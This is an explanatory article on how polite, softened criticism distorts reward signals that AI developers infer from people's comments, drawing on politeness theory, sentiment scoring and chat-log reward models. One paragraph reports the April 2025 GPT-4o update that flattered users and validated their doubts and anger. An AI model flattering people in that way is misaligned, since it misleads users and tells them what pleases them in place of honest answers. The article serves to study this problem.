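# How politeness and face-saving distort reward signals inferred from human criticism

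## Face, politeness and learning rewards from criticism

People often soften their criticism of someone's work to protect that person's feelings and standing, and sometimes their own. Some AI developers use people's comments to teach their systems what people want, and softened comments are easy to misread. Suppose a user asks an AI system for a short story and replies to the draft, "It's a good start, maybe the ending could be a little clearer." The user may mildly approve of the story and want only a small change to the ending, or may want the ending redone and have softened the request with a compliment and the words "maybe", "could" and "a little". If the system infers mild approval when the user wanted a new ending, it will keep writing the same kind of ending.

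### From a comment to a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system produces an output, receives a number (the reward signal) for how good the output was, and changes so that outputs with high numbers become more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this for ChatGPT by giving the language model a prompt, rating its answers according to several reward signals, and updating the model towards the higher-rated answers.

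In a game, the reward can come from the score, but nobody has a comparable formula for a helpful answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that such an answer should be accurate, relevant and polite, and brief or detailed depending on the need. Developers therefore use reward inference, which means estimating from human behaviour or language how much a person values each outcome. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a separate "reward model" learns from their choices, and its output serves as the reward.

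Comments carry more information than a choice between two answers, but a developer has to decide how to use them. The crudest method gives each comment a literal sentiment score, which measures how positive or negative the words are, regardless of why the critic chose them. If the story comment gets +0.5, the system learns to write more endings like that one, or to avoid them if it gets −0.5.

In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) object to reducing comments such as "Good start, but the code can be more efficient" to single numbers. Two different critiques, one of a redundant but correct response and one of a compact response full of typos, may both be scored 0.8. When a remark is mixed or hesitant, the choice of number can be arbitrary. This loss of information could push the number either way. Politeness is worse in one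 respect, because it mostly pushes the number towards approval.

Other methods keep more of the text. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places methods on a range from training on the full critique to reducing it to one number. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a reward model writes critiques and receives part of its reward when their core arguments overlap with those in human critiques. For both small models in the experiment, this worked better than rewarding only the final verdict.

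Luo and colleagues go further and drop the number altogether. Their "feedback-conditional policy" learns which responses tend to draw which comments, so that a user can later ask for a response of the kind that draws praise. For an instruction x, a response o and a comment c, the trained model aims at

π(o | x, c) ∝ π_ref(o | x) · p_env(c | x, o)

The first factor on the right is how likely the original model was to write the response, and the second is how likely the response was to draw that comment. In pilot experiments, the method matched or beat strong baselines that used numerical rewards.

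Politeness still distorts the signal when the whole comment is kept, because it affects the second factor. In an invented example, good and weak stories are equally common, and frank critics write "lovely story" about 60% of the good ones and 5% of the weak ones. A model asked for a story that draws "lovely story" would then produce 12 good stories for every weak one. If kindness raises the 5% to 30%, the ratio falls to 2 to 1. Asking for more exact praise should help, since few people will say out of kindness that code is "functionally correct, efficient, and compact" when it is not.

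Misread feedback can affect a released product. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, then began withdrawing it three days later. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal limiting flattery, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The case involved ratings rather than written comments, and OpenAI made several changes at once. It is evidence that a misleading signal can change a model's behaviour, but it does not show how often polite wording misleads.

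### Face

Explanations of why people soften criticism come from sociology and linguistics, and the evidence in this part concerns people talking to people. In *Interaction Ritual*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1967) defined face as "the positive social value a person effectively claims for himself" by the way he acts in an encounter. Put simply, it is the public self-image a person wants others to respect. Goffman called it "only on loan" from society, since other people can withdraw it.

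People therefore guard both their own face and that of others. According to Goffman, they leave embarrassing facts unsaid, give deliberately ambiguous answers, adjust an appraisal slightly so the other person can keep some self-respect, or deliver an unflattering remark as a joke. All of these change what a critic says without changing the critic's opinion. Goffman worked from observation and anecdote, so he describes a mechanism but doesn't estimate the size of its effect.

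In *Politeness*, Brown and Levinson (1987) sought to use the concept of face to explain why speakers of different languages build polite sentences in such similar ways. They distinguished positive face, the wish for other people's approval, from negative face, the wish to act without interference. A face-threatening act is an utterance, such as criticism, that endangers the face of the hearer or the speaker.

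*Examining Gender and Power on Wikipedia Through Face and Politeness* (Soubki, Choi and Rambow, 2024) applies this scheme to discussions between Wikipedia editors. It classes criticism as a threat to the hearer's positive face and a request as a threat to the hearer's negative face. The story comment threatens both, since the critic finds fault and asks for more work. A critic who attacks a draft also risks looking harsh, or looking foolish if the ending was unclear on purpose. Critics could feel that risk even when the listener is a program, although only experiments can settle how polite people are to programs.

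### Five ways to make one criticism

Mitigation is any wording that softens criticism, including hedges, indirectness, added praise and negated adjectives ("not very clear" for "confusing"). Suppose the user privately thinks the story's ending fails and needs rewriting. Brown and Levinson described five options for a speaker in this position. *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness* (Dimitrova-Galaczi) lists them in order of how much they threaten the hearer.

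The most face-threatening way to criticize is to speak baldly, as in "The ending doesn't work. Rewrite it." Because nothing softens the criticism, the words match the critic's opinion, and a literal sentiment score would be about right.

The user could instead use positive politeness, which shows approval and solidarity: "You've got such a great story here, let's give it the ending it deserves." Nearly every word is praise, and the user only implies the criticism that the story deserves a better ending.

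Negative politeness respects the hearer's freedom. In "Sorry to be fussy, but could you possibly make the ending a little clearer?", the apology and the question form leave room to refuse. The sentence also contains hedges, words or phrases that weaken commitment to a claim, such as "possibly" and "a little". Wilamová (2005), in *On the Function of Hedging Devices in Negatively Polite Discourse*, discusses awkward acts such as refusing, disagreeing and criticising, and treats hedges as markers that reduce the strength of an utterance. Here the hedges make the fault itself sound smaller, because "a little clearer" is a much smaller request than "rewrite it".

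Brown and Levinson ranked negative politeness as safer than positive politeness because, Dimitrova-Galaczi explains, a speaker using positive politeness assumes a closeness the hearer may not feel. A sentiment score would probably place the solidarity version well above the other sentence because it contains more praise. So a system cannot correct for politeness by subtracting more from a comment the more polite it sounds.

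Off-record criticism is left for the hearer to infer, so that the speaker can deny having made it. According to the University of Southampton's *Face Threatening Acts* (2009), a speaker who goes off record "cannot be held to a particular intent". A user who says "I had to read the last page twice" may be criticizing the page, or may just have been tired. The sentence has no negative words, so anyone scoring the words alone would find a neutral remark about reading.

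The last option is silence. The University of Southampton's *Social interaction and face* illustrates the five options with a person at a bus stop who has no money, and the fifth is to walk home without asking anyone. The user with the bad ending might say thanks, close the window and write a new ending. According to teaching material from Hong Kong Polytechnic University, people may choose silence when the act would be very threatening or the gap in power is very large. A collection of comments will then lack some of the most serious complaints, and no scoring method can recover them from the comments that remain.

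People combine these options freely. "It's a good start" is positive politeness, and "maybe the ending could be a little clearer" is negative politeness.

### The weight of a criticism

Brown and Levinson also proposed a rule for how far a speaker will go. They gave each face-threatening act a weight:

W = D(S,H) + P(H,S) + R

S is the speaker and H the hearer. The greater the weight, the more the speaker softens.

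D is the social distance between the two. The formula predicts that people criticise a stranger's story more gently than a close friend's.

P is the hearer's power over the speaker. *Politeness and Power* quotes Brown and Levinson's definition of it as the degree to which the hearer can impose his own plans and self-evaluation at the speaker's expense. We should therefore expect an employee to soften a comment on a manager's draft, while the manager can be blunt in return. Goffman reports a cynical civil servant's remark that nobody need consider a junior clerk's feelings when removing him from his post, but that a Permanent Secretary's feelings are "a principal element in the situation".

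Soubki and colleagues found a modest pattern in the same direction when they used a computer to score about 1.3 million sentences from Wikipedia discussions. Administrators, who can block other editors, wrote polite posts 5% less often than ordinary editors did, but were not rude more often. The data cover all kinds of talk, not just criticism, so the result supports the power term in general but does not measure the extent to which power softens a complaint.

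R is the size of the imposition, as the speaker's culture ranks it. For criticism, R should rise with the seriousness of the fault and the work needed to fix it. People can point out a typo directly, but they need more care to tell an author that the plot makes no sense.

Because the three terms are added together, a reader who sees only the comments, and doesn't know who wrote to whom, cannot tell how serious a fault is from how softly it is criticised. To use invented numbers, a serious fault in a friend's story might have D = 1, P = 1 and R = 5, while a trivial fault in a manager's report might have D = 2, P = 4 and R = 1. Both add up to 7, so both call for the same amount of softening.

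Because of R, the formula also predicts more softening for worse faults, so politeness adds a larger bonus to a comment as the critic's opinion falls. If the bonus were the same for every comment, it would cancel out in any comparison, and a system could still learn which stories people preferred. A growing bonus makes comments on good and bad work look more alike than the opinions behind them. If it grows fast enough, the worse story can receive the warmer comment.

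Brown and Levinson presented their theory as universal, and the main objection to it is that researchers found it fits several non-Western languages poorly. According to Dimitrova-Galaczi's review, Matsumoto and Ide argue that Japanese speakers use polite forms largely to acknowledge each person's social place, regardless of what they are about to say, and Nwoye describes face among Igbo speakers as belonging to the group as well as the individual.

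### Polite wording, positive sentiment and real approval

Politeness concerns the manner of a speech act, which can vary widely while the act stays the same. Soubki and colleagues illustrate this with two questions from Wikipedia. One editor asked another why he had requested a second review of an article three days after the first had failed. Another editor gave a friendly greeting and asked why a category was named differently from the rest. Both questions oblige the hearer to answer, but only the one about the second review comes across as rude.

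Positive sentiment depends on which words appear, and it can easily differ from politeness. For example, "I'm so sorry, but I found the ending confusing and rather dull" is polite but negative, while "Great ending, send it" is positive but shows little or no politeness.

Goffman observed that the acceptance people show one another in conversation is typically "working" rather than "real", because it rests on a willingness to pay lip service to judgements they do not share. Critics' comments often express this working acceptance. The aim of reward inference is to learn what the critic really thinks of the work, and neither the critic's manner nor choice of words is enough to establish that.

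Developers could train a model to detect criticism, however politely it is phrased. Soubki and colleagues tried something close to this in 2024, using a small language model (Llama-3-8B) and 1,850 sentences that they had labelled by hand. The model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms, was 0.73 for requests and similar impositions but only 0.56 for criticism and disagreement. Larger models and more examples may well improve these scores, but even a perfect detector would show only that a comment contained criticism, not how serious the critic thought the fault was.

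To measure this distortion, a developer needs the critic's private judgement, which is what the critic actually thinks of the work, recorded where there is little reason to be polite, such as on an anonymous form that the author never sees. Suppose a user who wrote "It's a good start, maybe the ending could be a little clearer" about a story would give it 3 out of 10 on such a form, and a system infers 6 from the comment. The overestimated approval is the inferred evaluation minus the private judgement on the same scale, which here is 3 points. It can also be negative, as when a delighted friend writes "I hate you, this is so good" and the system treats the word "hate" as criticism.

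## Scoring criticism by its literal sentiment

The clearest published method for learning rewards from the sentiment of people's comments comes from *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020). The study paired up 208 online recruits to play a simple game in which one player taught the other by chat. The learner had eight seconds per round to steer a robot around a screen and collect coloured shapes. Each shape was worth between −10 and +10 points, and only the teacher could see the values. After each round, the teacher could type anything they liked. Each pair played ten rounds, and the researchers used the resulting 1,040 messages to develop and test three artificial learners. They then recruited 148 more people to teach those learners live.

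### From a message to a preference

An artificial learner in this game has to work out a list of weights, w, which are the points the teacher attaches to each kind of object, such as pink squares or yellow circles. Two of the three learners did this by sentiment. They took two things from each message: a literal sentiment score, z, and a list, f, marking which kinds of object the message concerned. They then assumed that

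z ~ N(f·w, σ²)

This means that a message's sentiment equals, on average, the value the teacher places on the things the message is about, with random scatter of variance σ². The learner uses z and f to infer the weights that best explain them.

The formula treats a message as equally likely to sound too warm or too cold, so it has no correction for politeness.

To fill in f, the learner first sorts each message into one of three forms. Evaluative feedback is about what the learner just did. "Not a good move" scored −10, which the learner applied to the objects it had collected. Descriptive feedback is about kinds of object. "I think Yellow is bad" scored −16, which the learner applied to everything yellow. Imperative feedback is about what the learner should have done instead. Evaluative feedback appeared in 63% of rounds, descriptive in 34% and imperative in 6%.

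The paper's example of imperative feedback is "Top left would have been better", which scored +17, the same as "Keep it up excellent". The teacher is criticising the learner's choice, but the positive score does no harm because the learner assigns it to the objects in the top left corner rather than the ones it collected. So a system can interpret some indirect criticism correctly without modelling politeness, provided it identifies what the comment is about.

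The program that sorted messages into forms had an F1 score of 0.86, and whenever it mistook an imperative message for an evaluative one, the learner would assign the +17 to its own bad choice. Matching the sentiment to the right choice is harder outside the game. The game had only four corners, so a simple search for phrases like "top left" was enough to find the alternative. But if a user says of a story that "a quieter ending would have been better", the quieter ending doesn't exist yet, and a system that attaches the sentiment to the existing draft will record praise for the ending the user disliked.

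### Where the number comes from

Sumers and colleagues took their sentiment scores from VADER, a free program that looks words up in a lexicon. Hutto and Gilbert (2014, *VADER*) had ten people rate each candidate word from −4 to +4, without context. "Okay" scored 0.9, "good" 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5. The program adds up the scores of the words it finds and adjusts them for exclamation marks, capital letters, negation, the word "but", and degree words such as "very" and "slightly".

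Hutto, Klein and colleagues, in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, give the exact rules. A negation multiplies a word's value by −0.74, and the program converts the total s into a score between −1 and 1 using s/√(s² + 15). Sumers and colleagues multiplied the result by 30. For "Not a good move", the word "good" gives 1.9 × −0.74 = −1.41, which becomes −0.34 and then −10, as in their paper. The same arithmetic gives these scores for other short comments:

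| Comment | Word total | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Great move" | +3.10 | +19 |
| "It wasn't horrible" | +1.85 | +13 |
| "Hardly a good move" | +1.61 | +11 |
| "It was okay" | +0.90 | +7 |
| "Not a good move" | −1.41 | −10 |

"It wasn't horrible" scores +13, the same as a plain "good", because the rule for negation turns a grudging remark into a compliment. "Hardly a good move" is also misscored, because the code lists "hardly" as a word that slightly weakens its neighbour, like "somewhat", rather than as a negation.

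Hedges have little effect on the score. "Slightly" only moves "horrible" from −16 to −15, and "perhaps", "maybe" and "a bit" aren't on the list of degree words. Most of this scorer's overestimate of approval will come from added praise, negated adjectives, and critics choosing milder words.

Sumers and colleagues split messages at commas and scored each piece separately, which could make the problem with praise worse. VADER halves the value of words before "but" and raises the value of those after it by half, which suits the many criticisms that open with a compliment. Hutto and Gilbert's example, "The food here is great, but the service is horrible", scores about −15 when kept whole. Split at the comma, it becomes praise worth +19 and a complaint worth −21, which nearly cancel if the learner applies both to the same behaviour.

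VADER still works well for its original purpose. It reached an F1 score of 0.96 at sorting tweets into positive, negative and neutral, compared with 0.84 for individual human raters. However, the correct answer for each tweet was the average rating from 20 readers, and nobody asked the writers what they thought, so the result shows only that VADER can recover how positive a comment sounds.

### When neutral wording counts as praise

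In the live games, Sumers and colleagues scored each learner as a percentage of the maximum possible points. The "literal" learner described above averaged 34.7. A "pragmatic" version averaged 42.8, close to the 44.3 that human learners scored in the original games, even though the humans could also see their running score. The third learner, a small neural network that predicted the teacher's values directly from the messages, averaged 35.0.

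The pragmatic learner added two rules. It gave +15 to messages with no detectable sentiment, because teachers often typed just "top left" or "pink circles" to mean that these were good. It also marked down every kind of object that a message left out, on the assumption that teachers mention what matters. The researchers tested the two rules only together, so the results don't show how much each contributed to the improvement of about 8 points.

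The +15 rule makes sense in a game where people shout out the names of valuable objects. It could give badly wrong scores to off-record criticism, because the system becomes more likely to record clear approval as critics take more care to avoid saying anything negative. For example, "I had to read the last page twice" would get +15, more than the +13 for calling the page "good".

This kind of "pragmatic" learner is also simpler than a full pragmatic listener. It applies a fixed rule about neutral words, whereas a learner with a model of a polite speaker would try to infer why this teacher chose them.

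The researchers didn't record how gently teachers wrote or test whether gentle wording misled the learners. The game also gave people little reason to be gentle. The players were strangers, the stakes were low, and their bonus of up to a dollar depended on the learner's score, so a teacher who hid a learner's mistake could lose money. The experiment is good evidence that a system can learn preferences from free-form comments when people are trying to be clear. It doesn't show whether the system would do as well when people are trying to be kind, but the published data could help answer that, since the game fixed the true value of every object.

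### What one misread comment does

The effect of a misread comment is easiest to see with a single feature. Before any messages arrive, the learner's estimate of each weight is 0 with a variance of 25, so that nearly all of its guesses lie between −10 and +10. The noise variance, σ², is 0.5. After one comment with score z about one feature, the new estimate is

25 / (25 + 0.5) × z = 0.98z

Suppose the teacher's private judgement is −10. If the comment is frank and scores −10, the learner's estimate becomes −9.8. If the teacher softens the comment and it scores +5, the estimate becomes +4.9. Softening the comment raises the estimate by almost 15 points, on a scale where the objects' values span 20.

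The learner's estimate is also badly overconfident. Its standard deviation drops from 5 to 0.7 after a single comment, which leaves almost no probability on the true value of −10. More comments of the same kind increase the overconfidence, and after ten of them the estimate is +5.0 with a standard deviation of about 0.2.

Making the learner trust comments less doesn't solve the problem either. With a noise variance of 25 instead of 0.5, the polite comment would move the estimate to +2.5. This estimate is more cautious but still has the wrong sign, because a higher noise variance only pulls it towards 0 and the true value is negative.

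When a comment covers several features, an error in scoring it spreads across the estimates for all of them. Suppose the robot has collected three pink squares and one yellow circle, and the teacher's evaluative comment scores +5 when it should have scored −10. The learner's estimate becomes +5.8 instead of −11.6 for pink squares, and +1.9 instead of −3.9 for yellow circles. Similarly, a kind remark about a whole story would raise the system's estimate of every part of the story, including the dull ending.

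### Literal scores on criticism of real work

Researchers in medical education have used lexicons to score comments on trainees, and these comments are much closer to the criticism an AI developer might collect. Lu, Meaney and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Applicability of Existing Lexicon-Based Sentiment Analysis Techniques*, scored 20,455 notes that supervising doctors in Toronto had written about junior ones. The form has separate boxes for strengths and areas of improvement. The text about improvement should consist largely of faults, yet its average score was slightly positive on all three lexicons they tried. On the lexicon that runs from −5 to 5, it averaged 0.06, compared with 0.13 for the text about strengths.

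Politeness is one plausible reason, and Lu and colleagues mention the convention that feedback should not be harsh. But advice can sound positive without any softening, because it often names the goal ("clearer notes") rather than the fault. The lexicons also mis-scored medical language. About a third of the words they matched in the feedback were ambiguous in a clinic. "Patient", for example, usually meant a person rather than a virtue. Even after the researchers removed those words, the compliment "Thorough history, complete pertinent negatives" got a negative score.

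Bhanvadia, Saseendrakumar and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of bias and gender/racial concordance based on sentiment analysis*, ran VADER on 2,037 evaluations of medical students in San Diego. Only 41 (2%) scored below zero, and in most of these the evaluator wrote that they had seen too little of the student. Supervisors' numerical ratings helped predict students' final grades. The researchers found no clear evidence that the comments' sentiment improved the prediction once those ratings were included, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a useful effect.

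Much of the praise may have been sincere, since even the students with the lowest grade averaged 5.4 out of 7. But VADER counts "good" and "okay" as praise, while Bhanvadia and colleagues point out that these words often don't indicate a good rating in medical evaluations. If supervisors call their best students "outstanding", then "good" may be a polite way to express a doubt. The researchers also removed very common words before scoring. Anyone who copies this step should check the list first, because many standard lists include "not" and "but", and VADER can't apply its rules for negation and contrast without them.

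People who receive criticism seem to record it less gently than the people who give it. In *Assessing supervisor versus trainee viewpoints of entrustment through cognitive and affective lenses*, supervisors often placed criticism between two pieces of praise when they recorded their feedback conversations, while trainees went more directly to the criticism. A language model rated the trainees' notes about 5 percentage points more negative. This fits the idea that supervisors soften their criticism with praise and trainees remember the part that matters, though trainees might also play down the praise out of modesty.

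Academic peer review offers a harder test, because reviewers often give a score as well as written comments. Wen (2026), in *Decoupling Scores and Text*, analysed more than 30,000 submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference. Reviews of rejected papers still contained more positive words than negative ones. Wen attributes this to politeness but did not measure politeness separately, and the reviews include a section on strengths, where even a frank reviewer would use positive words.

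Wen also found that the best model using reviewers' ratings predicted acceptance with 91% accuracy, while the best model using text reached 81%. But those were different models. Gemini 2.5 Pro did both tasks and scored 84% from the ratings and 81% from the text about weaknesses. So at least for that model, the wording of the reviews obscured much less than the 10-point gap suggests.

Other evidence from peer review shows that sentiment can follow the verdict quite well. *What makes a successful rebuttal in computer science conferences?* (2023) used a small neural network to score each review from 0 to 1, counting anything under 0.5 as negative. Reviews that favoured acceptance averaged 0.44 and those that favoured rejection averaged 0.13. Even the favourable reviews were therefore negative on average, whereas Wen's lexicon made even the unfavourable ones positive. The point where a score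 changes from disapproval to approval depends heavily on the scorer, so a developer shouldn't trust the sign of a literal sentiment score without checking it against some known judgements.

### Do newer models fix it?

Large language models handle softened criticism much better than older classifiers do. *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification* (Rajiv, Kothur and Reddy, 2026) tested both on Amazon reviews, using star ratings to decide which were negative. mDeBERTa, an older type of model, classified 39 of 250 negative Japanese reviews as positive. The researchers judged that 97% of those 39 used indirect wording or a positive frame, such as opening with "The design is good, but". Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each classified 82% to 85% of those 39 reviews correctly.

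The 97% is less informative than it looks, because the researchers didn't report how common such wording was among the reviews that mDeBERTa classified correctly. In French, the large models made the opposite mistake. They labeled between 14 and 21 of 250 positive reviews negative, often because a satisfied customer had mentioned a problem, and only 2 negative reviews positive. A developer who replaces a lexicon with a large language model may therefore need to check for scores that are too negative as well as too positive.

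The test was also easier than reward inference, which has to estimate how serious a criticism is. The models only had to choose between "positive" and "negative", and the researchers left out three-star reviews.

Language models still have trouble detecting criticism that contains no obvious complaint. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026), which covers models up to GPT-5.2, found 2,030 errors in which models read a factual or statistical statement as neutral and missed the argument in it. A separate group of 813 errors included undetected implicit criticism. The texts were arguments about public issues rather than comments on someone's work, so the counts don't show how often models miss polite feedback. But if a developer combined such a model with the rule that neutral comments are worth +15, every criticism it misread as neutral would be scored as praise.

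### When the inflation cancels

A system can overestimate approval and still make the right choice. The examples from here on use invented numbers to show when the overestimate leads it to the wrong one.

Inflating all of one rater's scores by the same amount doesn't change the difference between her scores for two stories. If her comments always score 6 points above her private judgement, stories she privately rates at −4 and +1 will score +2 and +7, still 5 points apart.

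Even this constant inflation misleads the learner when it compares objects the teacher has commented on with objects she hasn't. In the model used by Sumers and colleagues, an object that nobody has mentioned has an estimated value of 0. If the teacher privately values an object at −4 but her comment scores +2, the learner will rate that object above an unmentioned one and return to it too often.

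The inflation also fails to cancel when a system adds up the parts of an output. The entries of f always sum to 1 in this model, so adding 6 to every comment's score has the same effect as adding 6 to the weight of every object. The learner then chooses which objects to collect by adding up their weights. If three objects are worth +3, +2 and −4, it should take the first two and earn 5 points. With the inflation, they appear to be worth 9, 8 and 2, so it takes all three and earns 1. Scoring a story paragraph by paragraph and adding up the results would likewise reward writing too much.

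### When raters differ

A larger problem arises when some people soften their criticism more than others. Suppose rater A inflates by 6 points and rater B is completely blunt. A privately rates story X at −4 but writes a comment that scores +2. B privately rates story Y at +1 and writes a comment that scores +1. The system scores X 1 point above Y, although the raters' private judgements put Y 5 points above X. The ranking is reversed whenever the rater who inflates more reviews the worse story and the difference in inflation is larger than the real difference between the stories.

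*Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) studies the same situation with numerical ratings. Two reviewers each score one of two papers, and each may use the scale in an arbitrary way. A common remedy is to ignore the numbers and keep only each person's ranking. That works if A and B have both read both stories, but a person who has commented on only one story hasn't ranked anything. Users of a chatbot are often in this position because they see only the answers to their own questions.

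Differences between gentle and blunt critics average out over enough comments if chance decides who comments on what, but not if the two groups comment on different things. For example, a system might give chatty answers mostly to newcomers, who comment gently, and short answers mostly to experts, who comment bluntly. The chatty style could then score higher even if both groups privately preferred the short one, and collecting more comments in the same way would only increase statistical confidence in that result.

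Sumers and colleagues found that their neural network improved more than the other learners when it used messages from many teachers instead of one. They suggest that the network may be vulnerable to individuals' particular ways of communicating, but they didn't examine whether kindness was one of the ways the teachers differed.

### When worse work gets more kindness

Brown and Levinson's formula predicts that people soften serious criticism more than minor criticism. Suppose private judgements of stories run from −10 to +10, and softening raises each literal score above the private judgement by half the judgement's distance from +10. A story judged +10 stays there, one judged 0 scores +5, and one judged −10 scores 0. The literal scores then run only from 0 to +10, so a developer who looks for outputs scoring below −5 will find none.

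Inflation doesn't change the order of the stories, but it makes random variation more likely to reverse that order in the observed scores. Suppose two stories' private scores differ by 4 points, and each comment's score varies randomly with a standard deviation of 2. Without inflation, the worse story gets the higher score about 8% of the time. With inflation, the gap shrinks to 2 points and this happens about 24% of the time. Stretching the scores back to their original range wouldn't help, because that would stretch the noise as well.

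The Toronto notes contain a hint of this pattern. Lu and colleagues found that as supervisors' overall ratings fell, the text about improvement was more often negative. Except at the lowest ratings, it was also more often positive, while neutral text became rarer. Supervisors may add more praise when they have worse faults to report, or they may just write more about weaker trainees.

If readers soften their comments only on bad work, training can also favour unreliable systems. Suppose readers express praise accurately but soften criticism by 80%, so a story they privately rate −10 gets a comment that scores −2. One version of a story-writing system always produces stories that readers privately rate +1. Another produces a +5 half the time and a −10 the other half, for an average of −2.5. Comments on the second version score +5 and −2, for an average of +1.5, which is higher than the first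 version's +1. Training would favour the second version, which fails badly half the time, even though every comment had the correct sign and the scores ranked all the stories in the right order.

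## Reading users' replies in chat logs

Any reply a user sends to a chatbot may criticize its previous answer, and developers can collect millions of these replies without surveying anyone. Researchers who train on them now mostly ask a language model how satisfied the user was, instead of adding up the sentiment of the words. This helps them detect criticism that contains no negative words. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, for example, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) count "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as negative feedback because it implies that the first plot wasn't good enough.

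### How WildReward labels a reply

In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on users' replies without asking anyone to compare answers. They began with WildChat, a public collection of conversations between ChatGPT and people who got free access in return for sharing their logs. In a trial with 10,000 replies, the language model gpt-oss-120b classified 82% as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive.

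For the full dataset, the same model sorted replies into five categories. The examples below come from its instructions.

| Category | Example reply | Training label |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection | "You didn't answer my question." | 1 |
| Error correction | "You forgot to mention the limitations." | 2 |
| Neutral or unclear | "Okay, next question." | Discarded |
| Positive engagement | "That's helpful — can we apply it to drones?" | 3 |
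| Clear satisfaction | "Thanks, this solves it." | 4 |

Peng and colleagues told the model to rely on strong, explicit evidence, and warned it that dissatisfied users often ask follow-up questions too. But when a reply is unclear, they let the model assess the chatbot's answer itself and label the reply as positive engagement if the answer is good or as rejection if it is poor. In those cases, the label reflects the model's assessment of the answer rather than the user's.

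The researchers next searched the neutral replies for hidden approval. They relabelled a neutral reply as positive if it came within two turns of a positive one and the two messages were similar enough in meaning. This rule held for 90% of the 20 examples they checked. It added about 12,310 positive examples, an increase of 29%.

These figures imply that roughly 55,000 of the final 186,000 examples, or 29%, are positive. If the trial's proportions held, discarding the neutral replies would have raised the positive share from 1% to only about 6%. Much of the gap between 6% and 29% probably comes from counting more kinds of reply as approval.

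In the last step, Peng and colleagues corrected 572 labels, about 0.3% of the data, from users who had complained when ChatGPT correctly refused a harmful request. With the corrections, the smaller of their two reward models scored a proper refusal higher in 90% of test cases, compared with 29% without them. For harmless requests, however, the share of cases in which it scored the helpful answer higher fell from 97% to 72%. So a few hundred labels that are wrong in the same way can greatly change a reward model's behaviour in one kind of situation. Labels could have a similar effect if users consistently soften their complaints about a particular fault, but this is an inference that nobody has tested.

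### From labels to rewards

The reward model sees the conversation and the chatbot's answer, but not the user's reply. It learns to predict the reply's label, y, by estimating the probability that the label is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The reward is

R = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

For example, if the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, the reward is 2.8. If the labelling model mislabels a polite complaint as clear satisfaction, the complaint enters training as a 4 instead of a 1 or 2 and raises all three probabilities for similar answers.

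The larger WildReward model scored 86% on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, well below the best rival's 95%. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more appealing style, it scored 70% and the best rival scored 63%. Peng and colleagues also used WildReward to train Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, and its average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6. Training with a conventional reward model instead raised it to 60.4.

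These results show that users' replies contain information about the quality of answers, but not that each label matched what the user thought. The closest test of this used 948 replies that Peng and colleagues had kept out of training, and WildReward predicted whether these were positive or negative much better than competing models. But the labels came from a version of the same pipeline, and the manual check looked only for complaints that reflected personal taste. If the labelling model had mistaken a polite complaint for praise, WildReward would have scored higher by making the same mistake.

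### Thanks, rewording and silence

A user who dislikes a story's ending might write, "Thanks, this is great! Could the ending be a little clearer?" WildReward's instructions put gratitude in the top category and a missed requirement in the second-lowest, with no rule for which takes priority. The drone example makes such replies harder to classify because it has the same form as a polite correction, a compliment followed by a request. A good language model may well tell the two apart, but Peng and colleagues report no test of this.

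Such mixed replies seem to be uncommon. Liu and colleagues labelled 443 user messages by hand and found only five that fitted more than one of their categories, including "Good answer could you please continue from 17 step". But praise is so rare in chat logs that even a few mixed replies could be a noticeable share of it. Liu and colleagues also gave each message only one label, so that reply would appear in their data as either praise or a complaint.

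A dissatisfied user may instead just reword the request, which Liu and colleagues count as negative feedback. In WildReward, a reworded request without a complaint could easily be labelled neutral, and the researchers would usually discard it. It could still be counted as approval if the labelling model rated the original answer highly, or if the user had recently praised something on the same topic. For instance, if someone says "I love the opening" and then neutrally asks for a different ending, the second message might be relabelled as positive. This too is an inference from the published rules.

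WildReward has no reply to label when a user stops writing. It doesn't treat silence as approval, but its data leaves out answers that made people give up and answers that left them with no further questions.

### Learning from complaints

Because praise is rare, other researchers train mainly on complaints. In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to check the messages in 148,715 WildChat conversations for nine signs of satisfaction, such as gratitude, praise and "getting there", and nine of dissatisfaction, such as asking for a revision. GPT-4 labeled 8,186 messages as satisfied and 27,711 as dissatisfied.

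When a user complained, GPT-4 summarised what they wanted and wrote a new answer to match. The new answer and the original formed a pair, with the new one marked as better. Training on these pairs raised the win rate of Phi 3, a small model, from 24% to 35% on AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. Training on pairs in which GPT-4 chose the answer it preferred raised it to 33%.

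Polite criticism does less damage here than in WildReward. If GPT-4 misclassifies a complaint as thanks, the original answer usually drops out of the training pairs instead of becoming an example to imitate. If GPT-4 classifies the complaint correctly, how severe it sounds matters less, because "a little clearer" and "rewrite it" both mark the original as the worse answer. Polite wording could still affect the new answer, since GPT-4 might change only one sentence of an ending that the user wanted to replace.

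Shi and colleagues checked GPT-4's labels against those of human experts, but didn't look at polite complaints separately. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction. The experts also inferred satisfaction from the conversation, so they could have misread polite users in the same way as GPT-4.

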